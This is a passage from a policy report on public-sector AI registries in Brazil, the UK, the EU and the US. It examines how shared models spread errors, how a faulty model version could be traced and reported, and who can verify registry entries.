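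CANChat also shows how unclear a shared tool's origins can become. Das and colleagues attribute it to Canada's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator and name Shared Services Canada among the departments that "adopted or adapted" it, but Shared Services Canada says it developed CANChat itself. The confusion may come from the register's entries or from the researchers' reading of them. Either way, an auditor needs to know who developed the tool to request the original tests. The auditor also needs to know which departments adopted it unchanged and which adapted it, because a fault in an adapted copy may not exist in the original.

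The LGA's *Community led innovation in local government* draws on answers from 22 British councils that piloted Minute, a central government tool that transcribes and summarises meetings. The British standard is voluntary for councils, and its scope policy exempts meeting summaries for internal use even in central government. Another central government tool, Extract, turns councils' planning documents into standard datasets. Digital Land describes it as exempt because it doesn't help to make decisions that affect the public. That reasoning would no longer hold if planners later relied on those datasets to decide applications. A tool could therefore reach dozens of councils without appearing in the registry.

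### When many bodies rely on one model

Suppose three agencies score the same 1,000 honest people, and each wrongly flags 10 per cent of them. If the agencies use separate models whose mistakes are unrelated, 271 people get at least one wrong flag, but only one person gets three. If all three run the same model on the same facts, there are still 300 wrong flags in total, but they all fall on the same 100 people, who get three each.

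Sharing a model therefore spares 171 people in this example, but every agency makes the same mistake about the remaining 100. If one agency wrongly refuses them help, they can't turn to another for a fresh judgment. Each agency would have an error rate of 10 per cent, so anyone who looked at one registry entry at a time would miss the problem.

Shared models can also lower the overall quality of decisions. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that employers choosing from the same applicants can end up with worse hires when they all use one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each employer's own judgment. Benefit offices don't compete for claimants, so the result applies more directly to public recruitment than to fraud checks.

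Buying models from different suppliers may not stop them from making the same mistakes. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. An auditor who used a registry to count suppliers could therefore underestimate how often a government's models would fail in the same way.

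Brazil's courts built most of their AI tools separately but rely heavily on Gemini and GPT models, and CNJ committee minutes record courts' concern about depending on private suppliers. Two courts that each wrote their own drafting assistant could be relying on the same model, but the catalogue would show two locally developed tools unless the courts named the underlying model.

The dependence is easier to see with CANChat. Shared Services Canada first ran it on open-source models and later added Command A, from the Toronto company Cohere, under a contract worth $339,000. One department can therefore change the models available to staff in 20 departments. The Government of Canada's *GC AI Platform* extends the arrangement by offering departments a common set of pre-approved models with security, privacy and compliance built in. Approval saves each department a good deal of work, but it doesn't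 show that a model performs well on a particular department's task.

Das and colleagues argue that tools such as CANChat standardise how officials read a case and narrow the range of perspectives when staff check a chatbot's summary instead of interpreting the documents themselves. This is a hypothesis, since they studied only the register's descriptions. Researchers could test it by giving the same files to officials with and without the tool and comparing how much each group's conclusions vary.

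### An entry that would help the next user

For safe reuse, the original entry should describe the cases on which the developer tested the model, including the base rate. From "tested on 12,000 files from Office A, of which 20 per cent contained an overpayment", Office B's staff could see that the result might not apply to them, which they could not tell from "tested on 12,000 files" alone. The entry should also give the share of true cases that the model found and the share of other cases that it cleared, because a single accuracy figure does not show them separately. In Office B, a model that never flagged anyone would be 98 per cent accurate but would find no overpayments.

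Each new user of a model should publish the result of a local test. For a tool that selects people for checks, this could be just the number of flagged files that staff examined, the share that were correctly flagged, and the date. The British form already has a field for performance figures, but a department could appear to complete it by copying figures from the supplier's brochure.

Every deployment also needs its own record, with a link to the original and a note of any changes. A single entry for the American face-recognition app Mobile Fortify, for example, would have hidden the difference in monitoring between the two agencies that use it. Without links between the separate records, it is harder to see that the agencies share a tool, or to find every copy when one develops a fault.

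A separate record for each deployment would be excessive for a meeting summariser in 300 councils, where a line naming each user would be enough. Separate records make more sense for tools that influence decisions about individuals. Even then, the first agency to use a tool has little reason to record its base rate for other agencies, and may worry that poor results elsewhere will reflect badly on it. Brazil's council could use its power to reward cooperation by giving funding priority to courts that publish test results other courts could use.

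## Can a faulty model be traced through a registry?

When a government office discovers a fault in an AI model, somebody has to find the other offices that run the same version, warn them, and reopen the decisions that went wrong. A registry should be most useful here, because an office seldom knows who else uses its model.

### One wrong score, followed to the end

In an invented case, a supplier sells public bodies a model that scores benefit files for checking. On 1 October a claimant complains that her benefits office is investigating her for no reason. A caseworker sees that she left the box for childcare costs empty, as the form allows, and that her file has a very high score.

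To explain the score, the office needs the log, which the software updates each time it scores a file. A good entry includes the date, the facts the model received, the model's version, the score, and what staff did next. This one shows that version 2.1 produced the score and treated the empty box as a zero. Engineers rerun the file on version 2.0, which handles empty boxes correctly, and get a low score, so the fault is in version 2.1, which the office has used since 1 March. Without the log, the office couldn't rule out a typing error or a caseworker's mistake.

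The office then looks up the model in the registry. Six other public bodies list it, but only two give a version. One runs 2.1 and needs a warning, while the other runs 2.0 and is probably safe if its entry is up to date. The other four give only the model's name, so someone has to ask each body's engineers which version it runs.

Four enquiries are not much work, and without the registry the office would have had to ask every public body that might score claims. The bodies that never registered are a bigger problem, because nobody will think to ask them. In late 2025, the registry of Brazil's courts held about a third of known projects. If this registry were equally incomplete, six listed users would suggest about twelve unlisted ones.

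Once warned, a body can switch the model off or go back to version 2.0, but it still has to deal with seven months of scores. Suppose each body scores 2,000 files a month and 3 per cent of claimants leave the box empty. Version 2.1 has then scored 14,000 files in each body, 420 of them wrongly. A body with complete logs can find and recheck those 420. One without logs must reconstruct what the model received from old claim forms, reopen all 14,000 files, or wait for people to complain. If the four unknown bodies also run version 2.1, six bodies have the fault, and together they would have 2,520 files to review with complete logs or up to 84,000 without.

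### Where each registry stops helping

| Step | Brazil's courts | UK records | EU database | US inventories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which version produced the output | On the case system's screen, but only the current version | In the record, if the department keeps it up to date | Only if the provider includes it | No field |
| Who else runs it | Courts that registered it; low-risk entries need no version | Bodies that filed a record, with no link between records | Public bodies whose entries link to the provider's | Agencies that named the product |
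| Who must pass on a warning | The court tells a national committee, which may recommend fixes | Nobody, under the standard | The provider, if it finds that its system breaches the Act | Nobody, under the minimum practices |
| Where the trace stops | At finding other courts with the same version | At finding other users | At the version | At the version |

The EU's database should be the best of the four for finding users. In the example, an investigator could find all six bodies through their links to the supplier's entry, but would probably have to ask each one which version it runs. Article 20 of the AI Act also requires a provider (here, the supplier) that finds its system in breach of the Act to correct, disable or withdraw it, and to inform those who use it. The supplier has the customer list, so its warning could also reach private users, which are not in the database.

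The British records would more often give the version but would miss some users, since a council can run the same tool without filing a record. An investigator could search the American inventories for the product's name but would find only the agencies that wrote it down. In Brazil, an inspector who had found the Sinapses entry from the case file could trace the faulty version to other courts only if they had registered the tool and given its version, and the rules don't require the version for low-risk tools.

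### Whether the logs exist

None of the four registries holds logs, so tracing a faulty model depends on each public body keeping its own. The AI Act will require bodies that use a high-risk system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. In the invented case, the fault went unnoticed for seven months, so an office could lawfully have deleted its logs for March.

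Brazil has the best evidence on whether public bodies keep such records. CNJ's Resolution 615 requires courts to record automatically when judges use generative AI in drafting, and to label documents that an AI tool produces automatically so that the system's logs show the AI's part in them. According to CNJ's committee minutes of December 2025, a survey found that about 28 per cent of courts had no automatic record of the use of AI in judicial decisions, and 23 per cent did not record it specifically. It is unclear whether a court could fall into both groups. The minutes also report that 44 per cent of courts had no store of prompts, the instructions that staff type into a generative model.

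The March 2026 deadline for adapting existing projects had not yet passed. If a drafting assistant turned out to invent precedents, a court with no automatic record of its use couldn't list the judgments it had helped to write, however complete the assistant's entry in the Sinapses registry. A court that recorded the use but not the prompt could list them, but might not be able to work out what went wrong.

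The resolution requires purchased generative systems to protect privacy by design, including by offering the option not to store prompts or to delete them. Privacy is a reasonable concern because prompts may contain litigants' personal details. A court could still find the decisions affected by a faulty model by logging the case number, time, model and version without the text of the prompt.

### Who must report a fault

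Brazil has the shortest standard deadline. Article 42 of Resolution 615 requires courts to report every adverse event involving AI to the national AI committee within 72 hours of identifying it. The definition of an adverse event is broad, covering incidents that harm the operation of a system, the security of data or the provision of services. The report must describe the incident, its causes and the corrective steps. Three days is a short time to establish causes, and the article does not provide for a preliminary report.

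The article doesn't require reports to include the tool's Sinapses registration code, although courts already have to show that code on their case systems' main screens. Under the rules CNJ set out for the committee in April 2026, the secretariat files incoming matters in the council's general document system by subject, origin and date. A committee member trying to find out which other courts run the faulty tool would have to search Sinapses for the tool by name. The committee analyses the reports and may recommend corrective action, but neither text requires it to warn other courts.

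Another rule could make a faulty tool harder to trace. If a court finds discriminatory bias in a tool and cannot remove it, the court must stop using the tool, write a report and cancel the project's registration in Sinapses. Other courts with a copy would then find no entry for it when they needed one. The rule for tools that the resolution bans outright is more sensible, since the court must record its reasons in Sinapses so that the committee can try to prevent further cases. It would be better to treat biased tools the same way and mark them as withdrawn.

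The EU's rule covers fewer events and allows more time. Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several countries. A provider may send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. The text reproduced by Osborne Clarke shows that the 2026 amendments did not change these deadlines.

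The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for reporting. The amendments have since postponed the rules for Annex III systems, so the first report about a benefits model should not be due before December 2027.

An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A faulty benefits score would most likely be in the last category. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) limits that category to breaches that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", without giving a number. In the invented case, 2,520 wrong scores across six offices might qualify even if 420 in one office did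 not. The supplier might therefore have to trace the fault before knowing whether it had to report it, and the offices that find the fault have no authority to search each other's files.

The draft guidance is more helpful on preserving evidence. Before telling the authorities, a provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Examples include updating the software involved, overwriting training data and modifying log files. This rule protects the evidence that is easiest to destroy. If a supplier quietly replaced version 2.1 on 2 October, the six offices would have nothing to test.

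Of the four schemes, only the EU's has an incident report that shares an identifier with the registry. The European Commission's *Reporting Template* (2025), also a draft, has a field for the system's registration number in the EU database. An authority that received a report could open the provider's entry and then find every public body that links to it. The number removes the need to match names, which has caused trouble in the American inventories.

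The amendments complicated reporting for products built on a company's own general-purpose model. Providers of these products usually report incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI supervision. The AI Office must pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. If people were harmed in another country, the authority there may have to rely on the first authority to tell it.

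The database's "recalled" status would be of limited use in the hypothetical case, because a supplier that recalled version 2.1 but kept selling 2.2 could show the recall only if it had registered the versions separately.

American agencies must act on a fault in high-impact AI but have no duty to report it. Memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires them to stop high-impact uses that lack the minimum safeguards, to monitor high-impact AI for changes in the system, its data and its context and, where appropriate, to offer people affected by a decision a timely human review. None of this requires an agency to tell OMB or other users of the same model about a fault. Agencies must tell OMB within 30 days if they waive a safeguard, so OMB may learn more about missing safeguards than about faults. If an agency ended a use because of a fault, other agencies could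 see from the next yearly inventory that it had ended, but not why.

The British transparency standard has no field for incidents. Departments use its template to describe risks and the measures against them. They could mention a past fault in a free-text answer, but the standard does not require it.

### A search for one supplier

In 2026 the United States came close to testing whether its agencies could trace a faulty model, though the cause was a dispute rather than a fault. On 27 February the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the Associated Press reported (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026). The company and the Defense Department had disagreed about limits on military use. President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the department, while Anthropic said it wanted safeguards against mass surveillance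 and fully autonomous weapons. Agencies had six months to find and remove the products.

Outsiders could use the inventories to quickly identify some of the affected agencies. On the day of the order, Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) named affected agencies using public records, including an inventory entry from the Office of Personnel Management. According to Government Executive, the consolidated 2025 inventory mentioned Claude 25 times, mostly at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

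FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* found mentions of Claude or Anthropic in about half of the 2025 inventories from 20 agencies, which it called "almost certainly an undercount". For example, the Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude, yet a spokesman said that roughly 100 of its engineers had been using Anthropic's products to write code. The exemptions for defence, national security and most research would have hidden more uses.

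Other uses were hard to see because Claude was inside another company's product. The Department of Veterans Affairs' entry for a cybersecurity tool attributed it to a firm called Andesite AI and disclosed that the firm reached Claude through Amazon's cloud service. If the entry had given only the vendor's name, a search for Anthropic would have missed the tool. FedScoop noted that agencies could have listed similar uses under Palantir, Amazon or Google, all of which offered Claude to government customers.

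The best account of how an agency searched comes from HHS emails that FedScoop obtained. The department first switched off staff access to Claude centrally, then told each division's chief information officer to start planning, with a focus on "understanding dependencies" and finding alternatives. It therefore relied on the people who ran the systems, although it had one of the largest sets of Claude entries in the inventory. Other departments may have searched differently, but there is no public sign that any agency relied mainly on the inventory to find the products.

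Searching for Anthropic's products was also easier than searching for a faulty version would be, because it needed only the supplier's name, and the inventory's form has a field for vendors. Few entries also named the model. NASA did so for two chatbots, listing Claude Sonnet 3.5 although the form didn't call for it. If that model alone had developed a fault, officials reading the inventory could have been sure of those two uses and would have had to ask about most of the other uses of Anthropic's products.

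Central access points worked faster than lists. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, removed Anthropic from USAi.gov, the government's shared AI site, and from its main purchasing schedule on the day of the order. For a hosted model, the account records of the office that provides access may show who uses it better than a registry does, and that office can also cut off the model. This doesn't help with copies that agencies run themselves or with models inside other vendors' products.

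The test was never completed, so nobody can say how many uses the inventories missed. A court paused the directive 27 days after it began, and GSA (2026) restored Anthropic's products. In late August a federal judge found the government's actions "illegal and baseless" (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). A week later a Pentagon official said the department still designated the company a supply chain risk, although the commerce secretary had suggested that relations were good (FedScoop, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026). By 27 October GSA had expanded its agreement with Anthropic (FedScoop, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, 2026).

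### No documented success

There appears to be no documented case of a government registry helping anyone find a faulty model or contain the damage. The nearest examples are ICE's face-recognition app, which became public through a leak, and the US prisons' PATTERN tool, whose errors were revealed by a legally required review.

Officials may have traced a faulty model without the public knowing, because incident reports go to authorities and committees that may not publish them. The registries are also young, and the EU's, which has the best links between reports, systems and users, has not yet been tested. But none of the other three has a rule that would lead an official from an incident report to the registry, so the lack of known examples is not surprising.

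Brazil could easily produce the first published trace of a faulty model through a registry. If the council added the tool's Sinapses code to the Article 42 report, the committee could look up the tool within the same 72 hours, write to every court that lists it, and publish how many reported the same fault. If the committee sent the warning to all courts, it would also learn how many had the tool without listing it.

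## Who can check what a registry entry says?

The body that uses an AI system, or the company that sells it, writes the registry entry. Suppose the French auditor reads in the registry that 60 per cent of the benefits model's flags are correct, staff review every score, and version 2.1 has run since 1 March. Any of these statements could be a mistake or a flattering guess, and the auditor needs evidence from outside the registry to check them.

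### What it takes to verify an entry

| Statement in the entry | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| The tool only selects files for checking | The contract, the instructions to staff, and interviews |
| Staff review every score | Logs of how long staff took and how often they overruled the score |
| Version 2.1 has run since 1 March | Dated deployment logs and the model file |
| 60 per cent of flags are correct | A random sample of flagged files, with the results of the checks |
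| The model doesn't use nationality | The code that prepares the inputs, and the training data |
| The model treats men and women alike | Test data that records sex, and a way to run the model |

Some of these tests need little access. If the 60 per cent is right, a random sample of flagged files should usually give a share within this range:

60% ± 2 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / number of files)

Suppose a registry entry gives 60 per cent as the share of files that contain an overpayment. If that figure is right, an auditor who checks a random sample of 100 files should usually find overpayments in roughly 50 to 70 of them. If only 40 contained one, the entry would almost certainly be wrong, and the auditor could establish this without reading any code. A sample of 100 couldn't reliably distinguish 60 per cent from 55, though, and even 400 files, which narrow the range to between 55 and 65 per cent,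 would barely be enough.

Code is more useful for checking what information a model takes into account. For example, it can show whether a model that never receives a claimant's nationality still receives a postcode or type of residence permit that stands in for it. But the code of a neural network reveals little without the weights it learned in training. An auditor who can run test cases through the model may learn more than one who has only the code.

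An agency could also let auditors check a model file later, without publishing it, by including the file's cryptographic hash in the registry entry. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the file, and in practice it changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector could recompute the hash of version 2.1 from the file the agency handed over and compare it with the entry to confirm that nobody had swapped the file. None of the four registries requires a hash, and this check would not work for a hosted model, because the agency has no file.

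### The EU: regulators first

Anyone will be able to read most of the EU database, but the power to check an entry against the system's documentation and data belongs mainly to market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the AI Act. Under Article 74, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, providers of high-risk systems must give these authorities full access, which can be remote, to the documentation and the training, validation and testing datasets they need. CNAF provides its own model, so it would have the same duty as a company if the model counted as high-risk.

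An authority can request source code only as a last resort. It must give reasons, need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and have exhausted the checks it can make with documents and data or found them insufficient. This order protects companies and usually does little to weaken oversight. It works less well when an authority suspects that the documents are false, since it has to work through them before it can see the code.

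If an authority finds that the company selling a product knows little about the underlying model, it can ask the Commission's AI Office to enforce access to information about the model. The AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The AI Office supervises most products whose maker also developed the underlying model. As supervisor, it can order access, appoint outside experts and impose daily penalties on a company that refuses an inspection.

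Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights have a separate power to obtain documentation. Legislators rewrote this power in 2026. Under the earlier wording, which the European Commission's *Article 77* page reproduces, these bodies could request documentation on Annex III systems directly and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Under the amended *Article 77*, they get material from the market surveillance authority, which must, where necessary, obtain it from the provider or the public body without undue delay. The amended article covers information as well as documentation and no longer mentions Annex III.

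An equality body with few staff may welcome no longer having to pursue each company for documents, but its inquiry now depends on how quickly another regulator works. If the documents are not enough to tell whether a system has broken fundamental-rights law, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test and must be closely involved in it.

Police, migration and border systems are harder to check. Only the Commission and data protection regulators, or other national bodies that meet the same legal conditions, can open the closed section of the database. An equality body without this access can ask what the section contains but can't search it. A police or immigration authority that builds its own system keeps the technical documentation on its premises, and only regulators' staff with the right security clearance may see it. The public also can't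 see entries for systems that companies are testing in real-world conditions, unless the company agrees.

Anyone who believes that somebody has broken the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The Act also lets people demand that the body using a high-risk system explain the system's role in a decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A French claimant whose benefits the fund reduced could probably ask for an explanation, but it is less clear that a claimant could do so if a score led only to an inspection. The Act gives state auditors no inspection rights of their own, so the French auditor would rely on national law.

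### The UK: publication and general powers

The British transparency standard doesn't give anyone a right to inspect a tool. The National Audit Office can demand documents from the bodies it audits, and the data protection regulator can order an organisation to provide information or undergo an audit when personal data are involved. Both powers come from other laws. A published record can help these bodies decide where to look, but they have no duty to check it.

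Departments can also leave things out. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* asks officials to consider how they would answer a freedom-of-information request for a full record of a tool. They should publish the parts they would release, and remove or make vaguer the parts they would black out. In rare cases, they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, and then they should not publish a record.

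Readers can spot a withheld field more easily than deliberately vague wording. The policy recommends marking a field that is entirely exempt and giving a general reason. One of its examples gives only "National security" as the reason, while another explains that details of the datasets could help hostile actors evade a defence tool. But the usual way to handle exempt information is to describe it more broadly, such as by giving the type of data instead of the source. The record doesn't have to show that officials have done this, so a reader can't tell whether an answer is vague on purpose or through carelessness.

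The policy is stricter about withholding companies' secrets. It warns that broad use of the commercial exemption would undermine the standard, and it expects each department to tell companies before they bid how much it will publish. A company that objects can then decide not to bid, which is better than arguing about secrecy after the contract is signed.

Because the exemptions follow freedom-of-information law, a reader who finds a gap can request the missing details and appeal if the department refuses. This works only if the details have been written down. The full record in the policy is hypothetical, and departments don't have to write one and keep it. If they had to file a complete internal version alongside the public one, the National Audit Office could compare it with the tool, even when the tool's existence is secret.

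### The United States: strong auditors, few views of a single system

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has a legal right to federal agencies' records and can go to court to enforce it. When it audited the tax agency, this access let its staff compare the agency's internal inventory with the much shorter public one. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside individual agencies, have similar access to their own agency's records. Both can publish findings, but neither can order an agency to correct an entry, and agencies were slow to act on GAO's recommendations about their inventories.

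These auditors choose what to audit, and an inaccurate entry doesn't trigger an audit. For high-impact uses, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) therefore requires agencies to do some checking themselves. An impact assessment must include the results of an independent review, but the reviewer comes from inside the agency. An agency can also waive a safeguard for a particular use if it tells OMB. So when an inventory entry reports a review, readers depend on the agency both to have done the review properly and to have reported it accurately.

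An appeal can also expose an error, because it makes an official review one person's case again. OMB's inventory form has a field for whether people affected by a high-impact use can appeal. In an unofficial tally, only 16 of the 445 high-impact entries in the 2025 inventory list an appeal route. This is only a rough indication, because agencies left many safeguard fields blank, some of the uses were not yet in operation, and a person may have a right of appeal under another law that isn't listed in the entry.

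Defence and intelligence are the largest gap. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to list individual AI uses, so outsiders have no entries to check. GAO and the inspectors general can still audit much of this work, and congressional oversight committees receive classified briefings on it. But GAO can't sue for records of foreign intelligence activities that the president has designated, and the defence secretary can stop the department's inspector general from pursuing some inquiries on national security grounds.

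### Brazil: rights for lawyers, prosecutors and defenders

Brazil's courts give named outside groups more access than the general public gets. CNJ's Resolution 615 lets the bar association, prosecutors, public defenders and government lawyers see an AI tool's settings and its audit and monitoring reports throughout its life. If there are signs that a tool violates fundamental rights, the bar, prosecutors and other entitled bodies can also see its impact assessment and petition the national AI committee to consider an audit. Where possible, representatives of the bar, prosecutors and public defenders should follow an impact assessment as a court prepares it.

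The committee's April 2026 rules, also from CNJ, strengthen these petitions. The committee's president can dismiss some requests without a hearing, but only the full committee can shelve one from prosecutors, public defenders, the bar or a federal public body. The president can also appoint a non-voting member, such as a prosecutor, to investigate a matter if a voting member reviews the work. The investigator has 30 days to report and can ask for 30 more.

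The committee can order audits and set deadlines for fixing any problems found, but it can't discipline a court that misses a deadline. It may also not get full access to the source code. Resolution 615 requires that auditors have a practical way to examine systems, but it doesn't require unrestricted access to the code if the court has other controls on data and automated decisions.

The council's late 2025 survey, which covered 157 projects by CNJ's count, shows there was little to inspect. Only two projects listed an impact assessment, seven listed a governance report, and 31 had no formal documentation. Courts must do impact assessments only for high-risk tools, and they had classified few projects that way. But many projects were still unclassified, and one was labelled "medium risk", a category not in the resolution.

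Resolution 615 also requires courts to publish each AI tool's intended results, actual results, and risk of errors. Yet only 13 projects had public performance reports. A survey taken after the March 2026 deadline may find more. Until then, public defenders with the right to read a tool's monitoring reports will often find that none exist.

| Access to source code | Projects |
|---|---|
| Only inside the court | 95 |
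| Fully open | 32 |
| Partly open | 16 |
| Closed, because the code is proprietary | 12 |
| Respondent didn't know | 2 |

Commercial secrecy explains little of why the code of 95 tools was closed to outsiders. Courts owned 133 of the 157 tools, and only 12 had closed code because of companies' rights. Courts could presumably have let outsiders see the code of most of the 95. Some had good reasons not to, since 75 of the 157 projects handled confidential data at least occasionally. But a court can usually show an auditor its code without the case files, unless it has mixed the two.

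### Access for those who can show an interest

Under Brazil's rules, a judge's use of generative AI is recorded automatically, but the judgment need not mention it. This also raises the question of who should see the record. The record is not a Sinapses entry, but it could show whether a registered tool played a part in a particular judgment.

The lawyer Moreira Junior, in *Transparência qualificada e uso ético da inteligência artificial no Judiciário*, defends keeping the record internal and opening it to the parties and others who show a legitimate interest. He treats the use of AI as a preparatory step, like asking an assistant for a memo. He argues that the constitution requires judges to publish their decisions and reasons, but not every tool they used. He also argues that automatic disclosure could provoke fearful reactions to the technology, and that judges who expected this might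 avoid useful tools. He thinks specialist auditors would control the technology better than a public that understands little about it.

He acknowledges that others may see the lack of automatic disclosure as opacity incompatible with a democratic state. His own argument partly supports them, because he compares AI records to preparatory documents under Brazil's access-to-information law, which opens such documents once the authority has made its decision. By that analogy, the record should become available with the judgment. His evidence on judges' reluctance is also indirect. It comes partly from a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, in which people who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking. That seems a better reason to check AI-assisted judgments than to leave the use of AI undisclosed.

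The test of legitimate interest is also hard to meet. Moreira Junior considers the use of AI relevant to a party only when there is a concrete defect in the decision, but a party may need the record to recognise the defect. An invented precedent is easy to spot, but a summary that left out the strongest piece of evidence looks like an ordinary oversight until someone learns that a machine wrote it. The resolution's article on these records lists only statistics, monitoring and possible audits as their purposes and doesn't mention legitimate interest, so a court could refuse even a party who had shown such an interest.

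A simpler rule would give the parties to a case the right to know whether AI helped draft the judgment, and which tool was used, without having to justify the request. The public would not see the record, which would remove most of the risk of hostile publicity, although the parties could still talk about what they learned.

### Secrecy and tiers of access

| Registry | What anyone can see | What affected people or their representatives can obtain | What official checkers can obtain |
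|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | Public entries, including instructions for use | An explanation of the system's role in some decisions | Market surveillance authorities: documents, datasets and, as a last resort, code. Fundamental-rights bodies: documents through those authorities |
| UK records | Published records without exempt details | Only what other laws provide, such as freedom of information | What auditors and the data protection regulator can demand under their own laws |
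| US inventories | Public inventories | Human review of some high-impact decisions | GAO and inspectors general: most agency records |
| Brazil's courts | The list of tools, and conclusions of high-risk impact assessments | The bar, prosecutors and defenders: audit and monitoring reports, and impact assessments | The AI committee: documents and audits |

All four arrangements give some people more access than others, and the arguments for secrecy mostly concern what the public should see. A supplier can fairly object to competitors reading its code, but that doesn't justify withholding the code from a regulator that must protect trade secrets, as regulators must under the AI Act. It is an even weaker reason to hide a tool's purpose, accuracy or supplier, since a competitor can't copy a product from its error rate.

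Some details in a registry entry help people evade checks more than others. Claimants gain little from learning that a model looks at recent changes in income, because few can choose when their income changes. But if they learn that the agency never checks payments below a certain sum, they can keep their claims under it. Agencies should therefore be able to withhold thresholds from the public, but not from auditors, who would need to know if a threshold had been set so that only the poorest claimants were checked.

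A registry that collected every model, dataset and log in one place would attract thieves and spies, and one breach could expose the weaknesses of many systems. This is a strong argument against a single store, but inspection doesn't require one. Documents can stay with the body that runs the system, as the EU allows for police files, while the registry records that they exist and who may see them. The AI Act also limits regulators to strictly necessary data and requires them to delete it when they no longer need it. A body under investigation could still alter its own files, but a hash in the registry would help reveal the changes.

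When access is confidential, the public can't tell whether anyone uses it. An authority with a right to see training data may have no engineer who can analyse them. The AI Act requires member states to give their authorities enough staff with AI expertise, and to report every two years on whether resources are adequate. Registries could show more directly whether systems are checked by listing when an outside body last inspected each one and whether it found a breach, without publishing the details. The EU's form has a field for a certificate from an outside assessor, but only some systems need one. Providers assess most Annex III systems themselves.

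### Where people can see least

In the EU, people who deal with the police and immigration authorities will have the least public information about the AI systems used on them. An asylum seeker flagged by a risk-scoring tool won't find the tool in the public database, and national law may restrict the right to an explanation. Asylum seekers can still complain, but they may not know they have reason to.

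The United States' public inventory lists the face-recognition app and the "Hurricane Score" that immigration officers use, and reporters and researchers have questioned officials about both. Comparable European systems would go into the closed section, so the best-documented use of a registry so far has come from the kind of entry that the EU plans to keep from the public. The American agencies may have lost some secrecy by publishing those entries, but the EU could at least publish the name and purpose of each such system unless the authority showed that doing so posed a specific danger.

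In Brazil, ordinary litigants may be the least informed. Fifty-six of the 157 projects in the council's survey generated text such as draft orders and judgments. Drafting tools usually count as low-risk under the resolution, so they don't need impact assessments. A lawyer can see on the case system's main screen that the court uses a drafting tool, but not whether the court used it to write the judgment in a client's case.

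Outsiders cannot even count the secret tools that British departments and American intelligence agencies leave out of their registries. The EU could at least publish the number of systems in the closed section of its database, by country and broad purpose. This would reveal nothing about any single system, and a parliament could ask why the number had doubled or why a large police force had registered none.
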